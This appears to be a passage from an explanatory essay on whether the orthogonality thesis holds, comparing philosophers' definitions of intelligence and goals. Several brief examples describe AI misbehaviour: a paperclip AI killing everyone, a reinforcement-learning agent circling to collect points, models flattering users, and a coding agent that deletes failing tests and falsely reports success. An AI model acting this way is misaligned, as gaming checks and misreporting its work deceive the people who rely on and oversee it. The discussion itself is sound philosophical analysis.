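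In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports a 2020 survey of philosophers that covered some of these views. About 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung discusses a strong form of internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have a reason or some motivation to do it.

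Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't guarantee a moral superintelligence. Internalists usually accept that a professor could give excellent ethical advice but feel no motivation to follow any of it. They only deny that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she calls something wrong. In the same way, an AI that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. We could refuse to call this AI generally intelligent, but it would be just as good at making paperclips.

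Intelligence could also limit an agent's goals without making it moral. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, imagines an agent's final goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, some much better for humanity than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests that if competing agents converge on one goal, it will be improving intelligence itself, rather than morality or paperclips.

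### Is the thesis true by definition?

The second complaint starts from the meaning Häggström prefers. If intelligence is just skill at achieving whatever goals one has, it may seem obvious that it can be combined with any goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) uses the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and identifies this view in a footnote with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If that were right, the orthogonality thesis would be little more than a choice of definition.

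A definition of intelligence may not mention any particular goal, but some goals could still turn out to be incompatible with high intelligence. The definition of speed as distance divided by time doesn't mention weight either, but that doesn't mean an animal of any weight can be fast. An elephant can't keep up with a cheetah, for reasons to do with muscles and bones.

Armstrong expected some philosophers to find the thesis too obvious to need a defence. He defended it partly because others had argued that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He would rather talk about efficiency than intelligence, and he shows how much the choice of words matters. It sounds plausible to him that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. The new wording removes some misleading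 associations, but a critic could say it also leaves out the capacity for reflection that made the first idea plausible.

Armstrong's concession that the thesis is "trivially true" of agents with a replaceable utility function is most convincing if computing is unlimited. Real agents can't examine every possible future. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* estimates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A player therefore needs shortcuts to pick out the few moves worth considering. Many of these shortcuts would still help if a designer changed the goal from winning at chess to losing, but they would be useless if the new goal was to make paperclips. Defining intelligence doesn't settle whether suitable shortcuts exist for almost any goal.

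Even with limited resources, though, the thesis isn't substantive on every scale. If we score each agent against the best program its computer could run for its goal, every goal is compatible with a perfect score by definition, even a goal whose best program only pushes a switch.

To avoid this, we need a standard that stays the same when the goal changes. Scores based on agents' own goals have trouble providing one, but a shared list of abilities could. Armstrong counts an AI as human-level if it can do any task at least as well as an average person, including writing ironic limericks and finding the best deal on Halloween costumes. Bostrom's definition, which concerns skill at prediction and planning, can work similarly. The thesis then claims that for almost any final goal, some agent could have both that goal and all of these abilities. This could be false if, for example, it is impossible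 to become good at conversation without caring about people.

Dung reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, most highly intelligent systems might become sensitive to morality. But Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a highly intelligent system, so his suggestion doesn't rule out systems that are insensitive to morality.

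Dung finds some evidence on the other side in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Developers can train systems to do very well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. If they choose the function badly, a system may become extremely good at something pointless, such as going round in circles in a video game to collect points. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. He also suggests that the reward function determines a system's final goal, in the loose sense that having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern. The evidence is weaker for final goals in a stricter sense, because a system that collects points might want them only as a means to something else.

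### Intelligence that includes choosing goals

Some researchers think that an intelligent agent should be able to choose its own goals. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists several definitions of artificial general intelligence, including one from Roli and colleagues that requires an AI to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". Whether general intelligence needs goals that come from within is one of the field's most contested questions, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). The paper cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on the role of emotion in forming preferences, which suggests that reasoning and wanting are closely connected, at least in people.

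An agent that can choose its goals won't necessarily choose good ones. In the podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, Blackman interviews the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who argue that an artificial general intelligence would be free to reject the values its makers gave it. If they are right, it could reject kindness as easily as an obsession with paperclips, so its freedom would hardly count against the orthogonality thesis.

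Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and suggest that intelligence could include the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. On their account, choosing a definition of AGI partly means choosing what kind of machine to build. The instrumental definition leads developers to build machines that optimise their designers' goals and can never question them, while a broader one would lead them to build machines that could object to a bad goal.

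A defender could accept the broader definition and restate the thesis as a claim about skill at prediction and planning, since a brilliant planner with a terrible goal is just as dangerous whether or not people call it intelligent. The restatement leaves open which machines are worth building, a question that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise but that the orthogonality thesis was never meant to answer.

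This kind of intelligence would also be difficult to measure. A tester would have to decide which goals were good before grading an agent's judgement of them, so the test would become another assigned task. The chess player could answer every question correctly and still want to lose. The tester could also require her to act on her answers, but would then be grading her motives as part of her intelligence.

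By contrast, *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) defines intelligence as accepting a goal and pursuing it, and wisdom as asking whether anyone should pursue it at all. In one of Chang's examples, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a repository (a store of program files). The agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the program, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. Chang argues against the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise. One of his arguments relies on the orthogonality thesis, but this adds little because he has already defined intelligence as working towards a given goal. His better evidence is that language models have become far more capable over several generations, yet they still flatter their users and there are still concerns that they use tools unsafely. This shows that, at least so far, a system can in practice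 be intelligent without being wise.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in living things. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. The unpleasant taste is also an implicit prediction that eating the berry would be harmful. Such values direct the animal's attention to the few things that matter to it. The paper claims that language models learn something similar from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. When someone asks for the most efficient paperclip factory, a model won't suggest feeding people into it, because that would be a very implausible continuation of the text. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

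Defenders can accept much of this. Every intelligent agent may well need some values to guide its attention, but it doesn't follow that it needs any particular ones. The values that direct attention can also serve many different final goals, just as the chess player's eye for strong moves helps her avoid winning. The paper says that developers must train language models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail. If a model's knowledge always came with the right values, this training would be unnecessary.

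The paper's more serious argument is that a single rigid goal would make an agent less intelligent, because the agent would ignore its other values and then have far too many possible plans to examine. Chess programs seem to be a counterexample, since they pursue a single goal superbly without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ games. But chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and a paperclip maximiser would have to deal with hurricanes, rust, termites and people. It could presumably learn shortcuts for these too, and treat them as means to making paperclips. Nobody has proved that this would work for almost any goal, so defenders of the orthogonality thesis still have a question to answer.

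### Three definitions compared

The table shows what happens to the orthogonality thesis under three definitions of intelligence. The first row uses a test that balances rewards and punishments, like the one with the red and blue levers. The definition in the third row assumes that some goals really are better than others.

| What "intelligence" means | What happens to the thesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
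| A high score on assigned goals | False for an agent whose final goal gives it no reason to respond to test rewards | The agent scores zero, however able it is. With beliefs that make rewards useful to it, an agent with the same final goal could score highly. |
| Success at the agent's own goals | Trivial if computing is unlimited and the utility function is replaceable, or if each goal has its own scale; substantive if real agents must meet a common standard | In the trivial cases, a suitable agent exists by construction. Otherwise, some goals might prevent an agent with limited resources from having the required abilities. |
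| Ability that includes judging goals | False if the agent must also adopt the goals it judges best; substantive if it only has to judge them correctly | The first version excludes agents with bad goals by definition. The second leaves open whether an agent could recognise a better goal and not want it. |
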